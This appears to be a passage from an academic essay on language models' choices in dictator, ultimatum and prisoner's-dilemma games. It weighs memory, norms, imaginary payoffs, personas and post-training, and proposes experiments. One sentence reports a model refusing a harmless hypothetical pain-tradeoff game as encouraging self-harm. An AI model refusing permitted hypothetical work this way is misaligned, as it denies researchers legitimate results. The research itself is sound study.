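In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) come closest to separating the effect of recognizing the game from the effect of the story. They had a language model write 100 stories for each combination of a topic, a real or imaginary world, and a relationship between the players. Every story was meant to be a prisoner's dilemma, but none stated the payoffs as numbers. GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of the stories about allies, 61% of those about neutral acquaintances and 44% of those about enemies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B also cooperated more with allies than with neutral players.

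The models often mentioned that a story was a prisoner's dilemma. If recognizing the game led them to recall a fixed answer, their choices should have varied less in the stories where they mentioned it. Robinson and Burden found that the choices varied just as much. Recognizing the game evidently didn't determine what the models chose, though a model may also have recognized it in other stories without mentioning it.

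The stories may not all have the same payoffs, because readers have to judge the outcomes for themselves. In one example, the World Bank gains "a short-term reputation boost" by going against the International Monetary Fund, and the two organizations have a strained partnership if both choose the uncooperative option. Readers can disagree about whether the boost is worth more than good relations, and an ally may reasonably value good relations more than an enemy would. Changing the relationship may therefore also change the payoffs as the model understands them. The order of the options also affected GPT-4o, which changed its decision in 21% of stories when Robinson and Burden swapped the labels A and B.

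*GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken (another name for snowdrift). This made 14 models choose the self-interested equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often on average. With no story, models chose it in 91% of 490 prisoner's dilemmas. The textbook answer to that game is to defect, so recall could explain the result.

Bare rules thus make models more selfish in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Cook and colleagues' experiments most models gave the most when the dictator game was presented as bare rules. If memory explains both results, models must recall the textbook solution in the first game and popular ideas about fairness in the second. That is possible, but it makes "memory" a much less precise explanation.

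Retelling a game doesn't always change models' behavior much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) presented a public goods game as a community project in which members make investments. Llama 3.3 70B remained highly cooperative. o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, still contributed far less, although its average contribution rose moderately. Both versions describe a group that benefits when its members contribute, so much the same norm may apply to both.

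### Crossing recognition with the norm

A better experiment would separately vary whether the model recognizes the game and whether a sharing norm applies. It would use two stories with the same payoffs and equally needy recipients, one in which people expect sharing and one in which they don't. In the first, a quiz show host tosses a coin, hands the winning contestant $100 and asks how she will divide it with the other contestant. In the second, a shopkeeper tosses a coin between two customers in a queue and hands the winner $100, and she may pass any of it to the other customer. In both stories, the two people are strangers with similar incomes, and the prompt states how much each would end up with. People should expect more sharing on the quiz show. At the Las Vegas bus stop, nobody who received casino chips shared them with the man standing nearby.

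Each story would then have two versions, one that begins by calling the situation a dictator game and one that doesn't. Bin Tareaf's test set already includes prompts that name the experiment. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that gives $50 in the standard game.

| Explanation | Quiz show, named | Shop, named | Quiz show, unnamed | Shop, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized result | $50 | $50 | No particular amount | No particular amount |
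| Learned norm | About $50 | Close to $0 | About $50 | Close to $0 |
| Preference for equal payoffs | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Habit of answering "half" | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

Real results would probably be mixed, and the design could measure how much the game's name and the story each matter. Suppose the average gifts, in the order of the columns, are $50, $40, $45 and $5. Naming the game raises the average gift from $25 to $45, and moving from the shop to the quiz show raises it from $22.50 to $47.50. The change of story makes a $40 difference when the prompt doesn't name the game, but only a $10 difference when it does. That pattern would suggest that the model follows the norm of the situation until it recognizes the experiment, and then mostly gives a remembered answer.

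Naming the game could change behaviour in other ways, for instance by making the prompt look like a test. A third set of prompts could give the game a wrong name. If the wrong name raised gifts as much as the right one, memory of dictator experiments wouldn't explain the increase.

Researchers would also have to check whether each model recognizes the unnamed versions, because a disguise that works on one model may not work on another. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 identified one disguised version of tic-tac-toe less often than several smaller models, though they played it at least as well. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified the game in every disguise.

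Researchers also need to measure the norm separately, by having some people rate the gifts using Krupka and Weber's method and others play both versions for real money. If the raters saw no difference between the quiz show and the shop, the stories would be useless for this purpose. Even if they did see one, a preference that takes account of what people deserve could produce the same change as the norm, because the second contestant might seem to deserve a share more than the second customer does.

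Disguised games with the same payoffs can't show whether a model prefers equal payoffs or habitually answers "half", because either would lead it to answer $50 in every version. Researchers would have to change the payoffs to tell the two apart.

Newly invented games would also suit this experiment. Besides their variations on the 11–20 game, Manning and Horton wrote a series of three-player allocation games whose structure was absent from the models' training data. Suppose the chooser can take $50 and leave the other two players with $45 and $5, or take $45 and leave them with $25 each. Neither option is an equal split, so a remembered rule of giving half doesn't apply. The second option costs the chooser $5 and raises the lowest payoff from $5 to $25. If a model chose it in both the quiz show and the shop, but stopped choosing it when it no longer helped the poorest player, neither a memorized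 result nor the norm of one particular setting would easily explain its choices.

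## What a payoff means to a language model

We recognize concern for others by what someone gives up for their sake. A language model told "you have $100" is no better off if it keeps the imaginary money than if it gives half away. According to one objection, its gifts therefore can't show that it has an other-regarding preference. Disguising the game or changing the payoffs can't answer this objection.

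### What a free gift can show

The first premise is right that costs are good evidence. A woman who gives away $5 of her own money must have a motive strong enough to outweigh $5, whereas the faintest motive is enough for a free gift. Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows how faint. Suppose that each dollar a dictator keeps is worth *m* to her, where *m* is 1 for someone who values money at face value and 0 for someone who has no use for it. If she has $10 and gives *g*, up to half, her utility is

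*U* = *m*(10 − *g*) − β(10 − 2*g*)

Each dollar she gives reduces the value she gets from money by *m* and her discomfort at being ahead by 2β, so she gives half whenever β is above *m*/2. The threshold is the usual 0.5 when she values a dollar in full (*m* = 1), but if a dollar is worth only a cent to her (*m* = 0.01), a β of 0.006 is enough.

A choice can show which way someone leans even if they give up nothing by making it. Suppose a model must choose between giving the recipient $50 or $10, and keeps $50 for itself either way. If it reliably chose to give $50 in many different stories, the recipient's payoff would evidently matter to its choice, though a norm could be the reason. Measuring how strong a preference is requires a sacrifice, but the premise that having a preference at all requires one goes too far.

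The objection also makes the even split harder to explain. If the money is worthless to the model and the model wants the stranger to have money, it should give the stranger all $100. Keeping $50 makes sense if the model dislikes unequal payoffs, follows a norm of equal shares, or chooses as though its own share were worth something.

Some models choose as though a payoff had value to them. Gemma 3 kept the whole sum in Cook and colleagues' plain dictator game, and R1-Distill turned down 37 points in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game to get 40. Neither model could spend what it won, but the stated payoffs can still influence a model's choices.

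Fair offers reveal very little about how much a model values its own payoff. Cook and colleagues estimated how strongly nine models disliked being ahead. Eight of the estimates lie between about 1.5 and 3.7, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for people, and the researchers conclude that these models are more averse to inequality than people are. But they assumed that each dollar a model keeps adds one unit of utility, and their data can't test that assumption. Offers in a single dictator game show only how steeply utility rises as the gift approaches half and how steeply it falls beyond that. For OLMo 2, the estimates (3.7 for being ahead and 1.1 for being behind) imply that utility rises by 6.4 per dollar given up to half, then falls by 3.2 per dollar. A model that placed no value on its own money would have the same two slopes, and make the same offers, if its dislike of being ahead were 3.2 and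 of being behind 1.6.

Making gifts wasteful would help separate these cases. If only ten cents of each dollar given reached the recipient, a chooser who dislikes inequality and doesn't value its own money would give $9.09 of its $10, leaving each player with 91 cents. A chooser who values money at face value would do this only if its β were above 0.91.

### How people treat imaginary money

People can also play without pay, and economists have long argued about whether pay changes how they play. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn. The most common finding was that pay did not change average performance. In one experiment it lists, by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, proposers in the ultimatum game offered 40% of the money when it was imaginary and 45% to 47% when it was real.

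Paying people made more difference in the dictator game. Forsythe's unpaid dictators gave 48% on average, while those dividing real sums of about $5 and $10 gave 28% and 23%. The share who gave nothing rose from 15% to 35%. In a second experiment, by Martin Sefton, dictators with about $5 gave $2.15 when nobody was paid, $2.06 when they had a one in four chance of being paid, and $1.23 when everyone was paid. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people want to appear generous but do less of it when it costs them money. In the ultimatum game, a fair offer is also prudent, which may be why paying people changed so little there.

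More recent experiments, however, found that choices vary more when the money is real. In the £1 experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, with 1,195 people in Britain, average gifts were around 42% with or without real money. When the money was hypothetical, equal or nearly equal divisions were roughly 6 to 10 percentage points more common, and fewer people gave everything away. *Imagine being a nice guy* similarly found that even small payments made equal divisions less common and both spiteful and generous choices more common.

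The published version of the British study, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), adds two experiments. In one, with £5 at stake, people were more selfish when the money was real. In the other, many participants who read standard instructions for imaginary payments still expected to receive the money. Only a blunt statement that "unfortunately, the money is not real" corrected this belief. So some of the "unpaid" dictators in the £1 experiment may have thought they were playing for money, which would have hidden part of any difference between the paid and unpaid groups.

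An even split by a model is close to the 42% to 48% that people gave away in two of these experiments when the money was imaginary, as it usually is for models. It looks very generous when compared with the 28% that human dictators give on average in Engel's meta-analysis. Part of the unusual kindness that models seem to show may therefore be an effect of imaginary money, either on their answers, as it would be on anyone's, or on the written answers they learned from.

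But people's choices about imaginary money still mean something. People also have real money, and they can draw on their habits and wishes about it when they answer. Whether a model's answers draw on anything similar is a harder question.

### When fairness costs a month's wages

If fairness competes with money, very large stakes should weaken it. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues tested this in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). They ran the game in villages in northeast India, where they could afford to offer sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the larger sum being worth 1,600 hours' wages. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject an offer of a given percentage, and the rejection rate approached zero. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015) reports that responders rejected only one of 24 offers at the highest stakes.

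The reason is that a responder who rejects a 20% offer loses 4 rupees when the sum is 20 rupees and 4,000 when it is 20,000. Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth found the same tendency in Slovakia, in an experiment that Camerer and Hogarth also list. The rejection rate for offers between 25% and 40% fell from 44% to 13% as the sum rose from about $2 to $48.

Proposers react less consistently to higher stakes. In India, average offers fell from 24% of the smallest sum to 12% of the largest, but the instructions deliberately encouraged low offers, and only 24 proposers had the largest sum. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* reports an Indonesian experiment with stakes of up to three times a participant's monthly spending. Responders accepted smaller percentages at higher stakes, while proposers hardly changed their offers. The responder's role is therefore a better test of whether a model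 treats a stated cost as people treat a real one.

### Ten models and five stakes

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) adapted the Indian experiment for ten models, testing them only as proposers and dictators. They asked each model to respond as if it were human, promised payment in cash, and pointed out that the lowest offer would earn the most. They used Andersen and colleagues' four stakes and added a fifth stake, 200,000 rupees (roughly $2,400). Each model answered 150 times for every combination of game, stake and starting wealth.

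The table shows the average share that six of the models gave as dictators.

| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 48% | 50% | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 39% | 13% | 27% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 23% | 25% | 13% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

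The exact versions of two models are uncertain because the identifiers listed for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 belong to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

GPT-4's share hardly moved while the sum grew ten-thousandfold. Sonnet 4.5's share did change with the sum. In every run, it gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly a fifth of 2,000 rupees. Someone who became more selfish as the stakes rose would give a shrinking share, and someone with enough money to feel generous might give a growing one. A share that falls sharply and then recovers is hard to explain by concern for the recipient or for money, so the amounts seem to have prompted different stock answers.

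The size of the stake does not readily explain the models' ultimatum offers either. In regressions by Polachek and colleagues, multiplying the stake by ten lowered human offers by about 4.6 percentage points, while the largest drop in any model was about 2.3 points. Repeating the instruction to respond as a human had a much larger effect. When it appeared again near the end of the prompt, offers rose by 15 points in GPT-4, 21 in Opus 4.1 and 30 in Kimi K1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

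Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees lowered its ultimatum offers in nine of the ten cases, by about 15 points in GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5. The villagers' wealth had no significant effect on their offers. Someone who dislikes being ahead should, if anything, offer more when she is wealthier, at least if she assumes that the other player is less well off.

Five of the ten models also gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject a low offer and leave the proposer with nothing. GPT-4 gave 49% as a dictator but offered only about 23% in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand the threat of rejection. The wording may be partly responsible, because the ultimatum prompt includes a long argument that a sensible responder will accept any positive amount. Either way, these models' offers didn't reflect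 the risk of losing the money as they would if a person had real money at stake.

### The same share of any sum

Cook and colleagues also varied the size of the pot, which made no meaningful difference to most models' offers in the plain dictator game. They regard this as a sign of consistent preferences. The result does fit a firm preference, because in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, making the pot a thousand times larger multiplies both the cost of a gift and the inequality it removes by a thousand, so the best share stays the same.

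A model that ignored the size of the pot would produce the same result. Cook and colleagues asked for the offer as a proportion between 0 and 1, so a model could answer "0.5" without considering the pot at all. Polachek and colleagues asked for an amount in rupees, which forces a model to use the size of the pot at least once. Cook and colleagues also fitted a straight line to offers against pot size, which can miss a pattern like Sonnet 4.5's, where the share is high for small and large pots and low in between.

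In a better test, a player who wants equal payoffs would have to give a different percentage of each sum. Suppose the recipient already has $30 and the dictator has only the sum to be divided. To make the two equal, the dictator should give $10 out of $50 (20%), $35 out of $100 (35%) and $485 out of $1,000 (48.5%). A model that ignored the amounts would give the same percentage each time, and a model cued by round numbers would be unlikely to give all three of these amounts.

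### What could cost a model something

In an experiment, a payoff to a model can be anything the model reliably acts to keep or avoid when nobody else's interests are involved. It doesn't have to be money, and the model doesn't have to feel anything about it. A researcher could then test whether the model gives up what it would otherwise keep, or accepts what it would otherwise avoid, for someone else's benefit.

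In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3, received that many points, and were told to score as highly as possible. With no further conditions, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then added to the prompt that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", with its intensity given either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating".

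On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was slight but switched to another option once the pain passed a certain level. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level. When the prompt instead attached pleasure to choosing 2, GPT-4o and Command R+ gave up a point for it if the pleasure was intense enough, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always took the points.

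These models are now several generations old. Some of the results look more like effects of training than evidence that the models were weighing the pain. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense", saying that it would not encourage self-harm "even hypothetically". Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating", as if it had misread the scale.

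The clean switches are more interesting because they show choices responding to the intensity of the stated pain. Keeling and colleagues themselves suggest that a model may represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to imitate a human choice, without being motivated by the prospect of pain itself. The pain in their prompts is as imaginary as the $100 in a dictator game, so the experiment can't answer the objection that the model's choices have no real consequences for it. It also doesn't test concern for others, since no other player gains or loses. A follow-up could attach the pain to a second player and compare the pain levels at which the model gives up its point in the two versions. Even then, a model might spare the other player only because it was trained to avoid causing harm.

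It is harder to set up an experiment in which a model actually loses something by giving. The obvious thing for it to lose is reward, the score that training uses to make some answers more likely than others. A model normally receives no reward for its answers once training is finished, so giving money away in a later experiment can't reduce it. During training, people may well have approved of fair answers, in which case giving half earned more reward than keeping the money. A researcher could train a model further and reward it for keeping the money, but this would tend to remove the model's generosity, whatever its source, rather than measure it.

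Computing time is more promising. A model working on a long task might have a fixed allowance of text it can still write, while another model needs some of that allowance to finish its own task. Giving some away would actually reduce what the first model can do. The researcher should first check that the model uses its allowance sparingly when it works alone, because giving away what it would otherwise waste is no sacrifice. However, the unfinished task belongs to a user, who would bear much of the loss, and a well-trained assistant might refuse to share out of loyalty to that user.

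Ending a conversation partly avoids this problem because the choice is real. If a model consistently left a certain kind of conversation when it was free to, a researcher could test whether it stayed when leaving would harm a third person. But assistants are trained to keep helping, so the researcher would need a control in which staying benefits nobody.

A model that works as an agent may also control real money, but the money usually belongs to someone else, who loses whatever the model gives away. The closest equivalent to the $10 that a person divides in a dictator game would be a budget that the model could spend as it liked on tools or data for its own work, with any unspent money going to no one. Giving money away would then leave the model with less to spend on its work.

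### Predicting what a model does with other people's money

Someone about to let a model handle payments wants to know whether its answers about imaginary money predict how it will divide real money. She may not care whether the model gives anything up by being generous. If the answers do predict its behavior, they reveal a disposition that affects other people, even if the model never sacrifices anything. This is the best reply to the no-cost objection because it drops the claim that the gifts are sacrifices and keeps a claim that researchers can test.

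Mistral Small 3.1, like Llama 4 Scout, was far less generous as an adviser in Cook and colleagues' experiment. It gave about 44% of the money as Player A and about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as the person dividing the money, but recommended giving only about 1% when advising Player A. An agent that manages an owner's money is much more like the adviser than like Player A. A fair offer in the standard game may therefore predict nothing about what the agent would do, and a useful hypothetical question has to put the model in the agent's position.

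To support the reply, researchers would need to ask many models how they would divide a sum in a working role, and later give the same models that role with real payments and no sign of a test. The two sets of amounts wouldn't have to match. Forsythe's paid dictators gave about half as much as his unpaid ones. If four models said they would pass on 50%, 40%, 20% and 0%, and actually passed on 25%, 20%, 12% and 0%, their answers would be exaggerated but still useful, because they would rank the models correctly. The answers should also predict how a model's payments change. A model that says it would give less to someone who needs less should do so when it makes the payment.

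A correlation of this kind could still arise because both situations trigger the same norm, or because some models follow instructions more closely than others. Researchers could test for a closer connection by training a copy of a model only to keep more for itself in imaginary games. If the copy also became less generous with real money, the two kinds of choice would probably share a source. If it divided real money as before, its imaginary gifts would have been a poor guide to its real payments.

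## Answering as a typical person or as the assistant

A model can respond to a dictator game prompt by predicting what people do, advising what a player should do, or making its own choice. Anyone who wants to use its hypothetical gifts to predict how it will handle real money first needs to know which of these it was doing.

| Prompt | Asks for | Reasonable answers |
|---|---|---|
| "People in an experiment each received $100 and could give any of it to a stranger. How much did they typically give?" | A forecast | About $28 on average |
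| "A player has $100 and can give any of it to a stranger. How much should she give?" | Advice | $50 if she wants to be fair, $0 if she wants to earn the most |
| "You have $100 and can give any of it to a stranger. How much do you give?" | A choice | Any amount |

Only a forecast of what a typical person would do has a correct answer. In Engel's meta-analysis, 36% of dictators gave nothing and the overall average was 28%, so the rest must have given about 44% on average. A model that imitated individual participants well would keep everything in about 36 of 100 runs. GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 runs of Wang and colleagues' game, so it wasn't imitating the variation among human players.

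Real prompts often mix the three requests. Polachek and colleagues asked models what they would offer but also told them to respond as if human, which turns a choice into something like a forecast. Other models have taken "you" literally, including one quoted by Wang and colleagues that replied, "I am not capable of making decisions on my own." Researchers usually discard such replies, and only four of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed report how many there were. The remaining answers come from runs in which the model responded as a player, and we often can't tell what kind of player it was acting as.

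### Models as simulated participants

Some researchers want models to predict what people would do. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed using models as stand-ins for people. They called the stand-in *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational person of economic theory. Economists give *Homo economicus* a budget and preferences and deduce what it will do, whereas with *Homo silicus* they write these into a prompt and run the model. Horton and colleagues say explicitly that they want to learn about humans and are not studying the models' own behavior.

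The first version of the paper used GPT-3. A 2026 version tests newer models on six dictator games from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In each game, the dictator picks one of two ways to divide points between the players. In one game, 52% of people chose 400 points for each player over a division with a larger total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model played each game 100 times without a persona. They also played as characters who cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff, or only about their own payoff.

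Without a persona, the models did not choose much like people. Llama tended to choose selfishly, and the others tended to choose the largest total payoff. Horton and colleagues point out that the original experiment is almost certainly in all four models' training data, so the models apparently weren't repeating its results. With a persona, the models nearly always chose as it called for. Changing a single sentence in the prompt could switch GPT-4o from selfish to egalitarian choices.

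Horton and colleagues then looked for the mixture of characters that best matched the human choices. For GPT-4o, it was 53% selfish players, 37% who maximized the total and 10% egalitarians. For the other three models, the mixture contained no egalitarians. They tested the mixtures on more complicated games not used in the fitting. The mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas. The square roots of these figures give a typical error in the predicted share of people choosing an option of about 31 percentage points for the mixtures and about 43 for the models without personas.

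The mixture's 53% selfish share describes the people the researchers were trying to match, not GPT-4o itself. A model can simulate selfish people without being selfish, so even a perfect simulation would be no evidence of what the model prefers when nobody assigns it a character.

Simulated attitudes can also persist when a scenario is reworded. Horton and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with various political views and judge a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. Characters further to the left generally found the increase less fair. GPT-4 then wrote ten new stories meant to produce different answers, but the pattern remained. A model that behaves consistently in many disguised games could therefore be playing the same role in all of them.

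### Is the assistant a role too?

On one influential view, a chatbot is always playing a role, even when nobody assigns it one. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) start from the fact that a base model continues text. If the text introduces a helpful assistant and then gives a user's question, the most likely continuation is the reply such an assistant would give.

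Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits. They conclude that the underlying model has no preferences of its own and that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, the $50 gift comes from a character, and there is no other giver behind it whose wishes we could discover.

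But their paper is about base models, and post-training makes one character the default. In its "persona selection model", Anthropic also describes a chatbot as a simulated character, the Assistant, but treats that character's traits as a key influence on what the chatbot does. Chatbots seem to need little prompting to play this default character. Einwiller and colleagues compared system prompts in the dictator game, including an empty one, and found that short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually made little difference. Longer ones sometimes did. For instance, the system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous.

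The assistant's habits can also show when a model plays another character. Cook and colleagues had seven models play the dictator game as 60 fictional Americans, each with an age, job, home town and personality. In six of the models, the choice of character explained less than 6% of the variation in gifts. Sixty real people would probably have differed much more. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and cited her professional values as the reason. In the seventh model, Gemma 3, the character explained about two thirds of the variation.

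Horton's characters changed what models chose because each had a stated goal. Cook's characters had a job and a home town but no stated goal, so most of the models seem to have given their usual answer. If models are always playing a role, some roles are evidently much harder to displace than others.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that a character can have desires even if a model is only simulating it. They contrast chatbots with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen. Roberta's mind explains what the Queen does more simply, so we don't need to credit the Queen with a mind. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot has no comparable player behind it, so the best way to predict the conversation is to attribute beliefs and desires to the character. On a theory of mind associated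 with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which they assume for the sake of argument, that is enough for the character to have them.

Chalmers takes a similar position in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He credits chatbots with "quasi-desires" and ties each chatbot to a particular conversation. If either view is right, the assistant could prefer equal payoffs even though the network that produces it prefers nothing. But by the same reasoning, Horton's selfish character would have a selfish preference for as long as its conversation lasted. Predicting what a model will do still requires finding out which character will appear and how stable it is.

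"Role play" may also be too loose a term to settle the matter. Dung and Thormann (2026) complain that researchers use it in different and potentially contradictory ways, and there is evidence that it covers quite different things inside a model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play Darwin and other historical figures. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to score how strongly the models represented various statements as true, on a scale where false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

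Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play a character barely changed how it represented the truth. Training it on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's outdated beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trained the model to describe itself as the character, raised them by 0.12. When someone challenged one of these beliefs, the more thoroughly trained model defended it 62% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained only on the 300 answers.

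Sturgeon and colleagued measured beliefs about facts, not preferences, and they accept that their probes may track something other than belief. Still, an extensively trained assistant may be more than a superficial performance, even if a character introduced by one line in a prompt is not.

### Playing and advising

Cook and colleagues described their plain dictator game in three ways. In one, the model helps Player A decide how much to offer Player B. In another, the model is itself Player A. In the third, the user says that a pot "must be divided between us", which makes the user the recipient. The table shows the average share offered when the prompt didn't ask for reasons, calculated from their regressions, leaving out the small effect of pot size.

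| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
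| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.2 changed the most, each giving away roughly 45 percentage points more as the dictator than it recommended as an adviser. If Scout's giving simply reflected a preference for Player B to have money, it should have recommended a gift as readily as it made one, because Player B receives the same amount either way.

A sense of duty to Player A could explain the difference. An accountant who gives generously to charity still looks for every deduction her client is entitled to. Scout could likewise prefer equal payoffs but set that preference aside when working for someone else. So the 1% recommendation doesn't prove that the 45% gift reflected no real preference, though it does show that any such preference is easily overridden.

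But the adviser's prompt also ends with a reminder that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible, while the other two prompts mention no objective. Scout may have been following that reminder rather than a sense of duty. And "You are Player A" gives Scout a role without any motives, so Scout may have supplied those it expects of a typical or decent player.

Asking Scout to advise Player A without the reminder would help explain the low offer. If Scout then recommended about 45%, the reminder must have caused the low offer. If it still recommended about 1%, duty would be a better explanation, perhaps combined with an assumption that clients want money. Another test would be to tell Scout that Player A wants to treat Player B fairly, since a dutiful adviser should then recommend an even split.

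A wish to please the user doesn't explain most of the generosity in the table. It fits the results for Llama 4 Maverick, which gave a substantial share only when the user was the recipient, but both Mistral Small models gave far less to the user than to Player B.

OLMo 2 and Phi 4 advised giving away about half, which was poor advice for a player who wanted points and could not be hurt by a rejection. Phi 4 may have been confused, since it had justified one of its own offers as if a rejection would cost it money. A habit of answering "half" would also explain both models' results.

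### Base models and post-trained models

If post-training creates the assistant, comparing a model before and after post-training should show what the assistant adds. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on how well they predict what people did in games.

The main comparison used 10,050 decisions that people had made while playing multi-round games against language models. In one game, players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. In another, a buyer decided over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's claims. The games also included price negotiations and repeated two-by-two games, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

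Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words. They rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 1, so 0.54 for "accept" and 0.36 for "reject" would become 0.6 and 0.4. They compared models in pairs, and the model whose probabilities correlated better with the human decisions won. They left out pairs in which either model put too little probability on the valid answers or neither model predicted well.

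| Human decisions | Wins for the base model | Wins for the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum | 75 | 4 |
| Buyer and seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-by-two games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-by-two games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's choices better than post-trained models in multi-round games, by 213 pairs to 22 (nearly 10 to 1), but worse in one-shot games and lotteries. Within bargaining games, post-trained models likewise predicted the first round better, by 61 pairs to 32, while base models predicted later rounds better, by 82 to 4. Post-training can't simply have damaged the models' knowledge of people, because post-trained models would then have done worse everywhere. Prompt format doesn't explain the result either, since base models still did better in multi-round games, by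 about 5 to 1, when both models received identical prompts.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models normative, so that they predict what people ought to do. Raters reward cooperative and fair answers, whereas people who have played several rounds together also bluff and retaliate. They cite a formula for how this kind of training changes a model. If a base model gives answer *x* the probability π₀(*x*), the ideal trained model gives it a probability proportional to

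π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/τ)

where *r* is the reward for the answer and τ sets how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Suppose a base model keeps everything in 40% of dictator games and gives half in the other 60%. If giving half earns a reward of 1, keeping everything earns 0 and τ is 0.5, the trained model gives half about 92% of the time. Modest approval for fairness could thus turn a mixed population of dictators into an assistant that almost always splits equally, much as GPT-4o did.

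The one-shot results, however, support a different sense of "normative". In those games, post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which each player does best given what the other does, compared with 0.28 for base models. Human choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, so moving towards it improved the predictions. But raters often disagree with the equilibrium answer. In the dictator game, for example, the equilibrium is to keep everything, so a shift towards it would make a model's gifts smaller.

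Predicting a choice also doesn't show what a model would choose for itself. The standard prompt stops where the player's decision belongs, so a post-trained model may have given its own decision instead of predicting the player's. This can't fully explain why base models predicted better, because they also won 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt explicitly asked for a prediction of human behavior. But the models had to answer without any reasoning, which may have handicapped those trained to reason first. The decisions were also choices between two or three options, and none was a gift in a dictator game.

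To find out whether post-training produces the even split, researchers would have to run the dictator game on both a base model and its post-trained version. They can't simply give the base model the usual request, because it has no default character to answer as. Given a passage that reads "Participant 14 received $100 and gave the stranger", it would predict how much Participant 14 gave. It might predict a different amount for a saint in a novel or a helpful assistant in a transcript.

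Researchers could give a base model all of these openings and compare its answers with the post-trained model's choice. If the base model often kept everything as Participant 14 but gave half as a helpful assistant, it would already have learned from its training text to associate the even split with the assistant character, and post-training would mainly have selected that character. If the base model also kept most of the money as the assistant, the generosity would more likely come from post-training.

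## A model's choices, its predictions of people and its norm ratings

A model can choose how much to give in the dictator game, predict what most people would give, and rate how appropriate each possible gift is. Researchers can ask for these answers in separate conversations, so that no answer appears in the prompt for another, and then compare them.

If the model recalls how people played, its gifts should follow its predictions of what people give. If it applies a norm, they should follow its norm ratings. If it cares what the recipient ends up with, they should depend on how each gift affects the recipient, even when the predictions and ratings favor a different gift.

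### A $10 game in three versions

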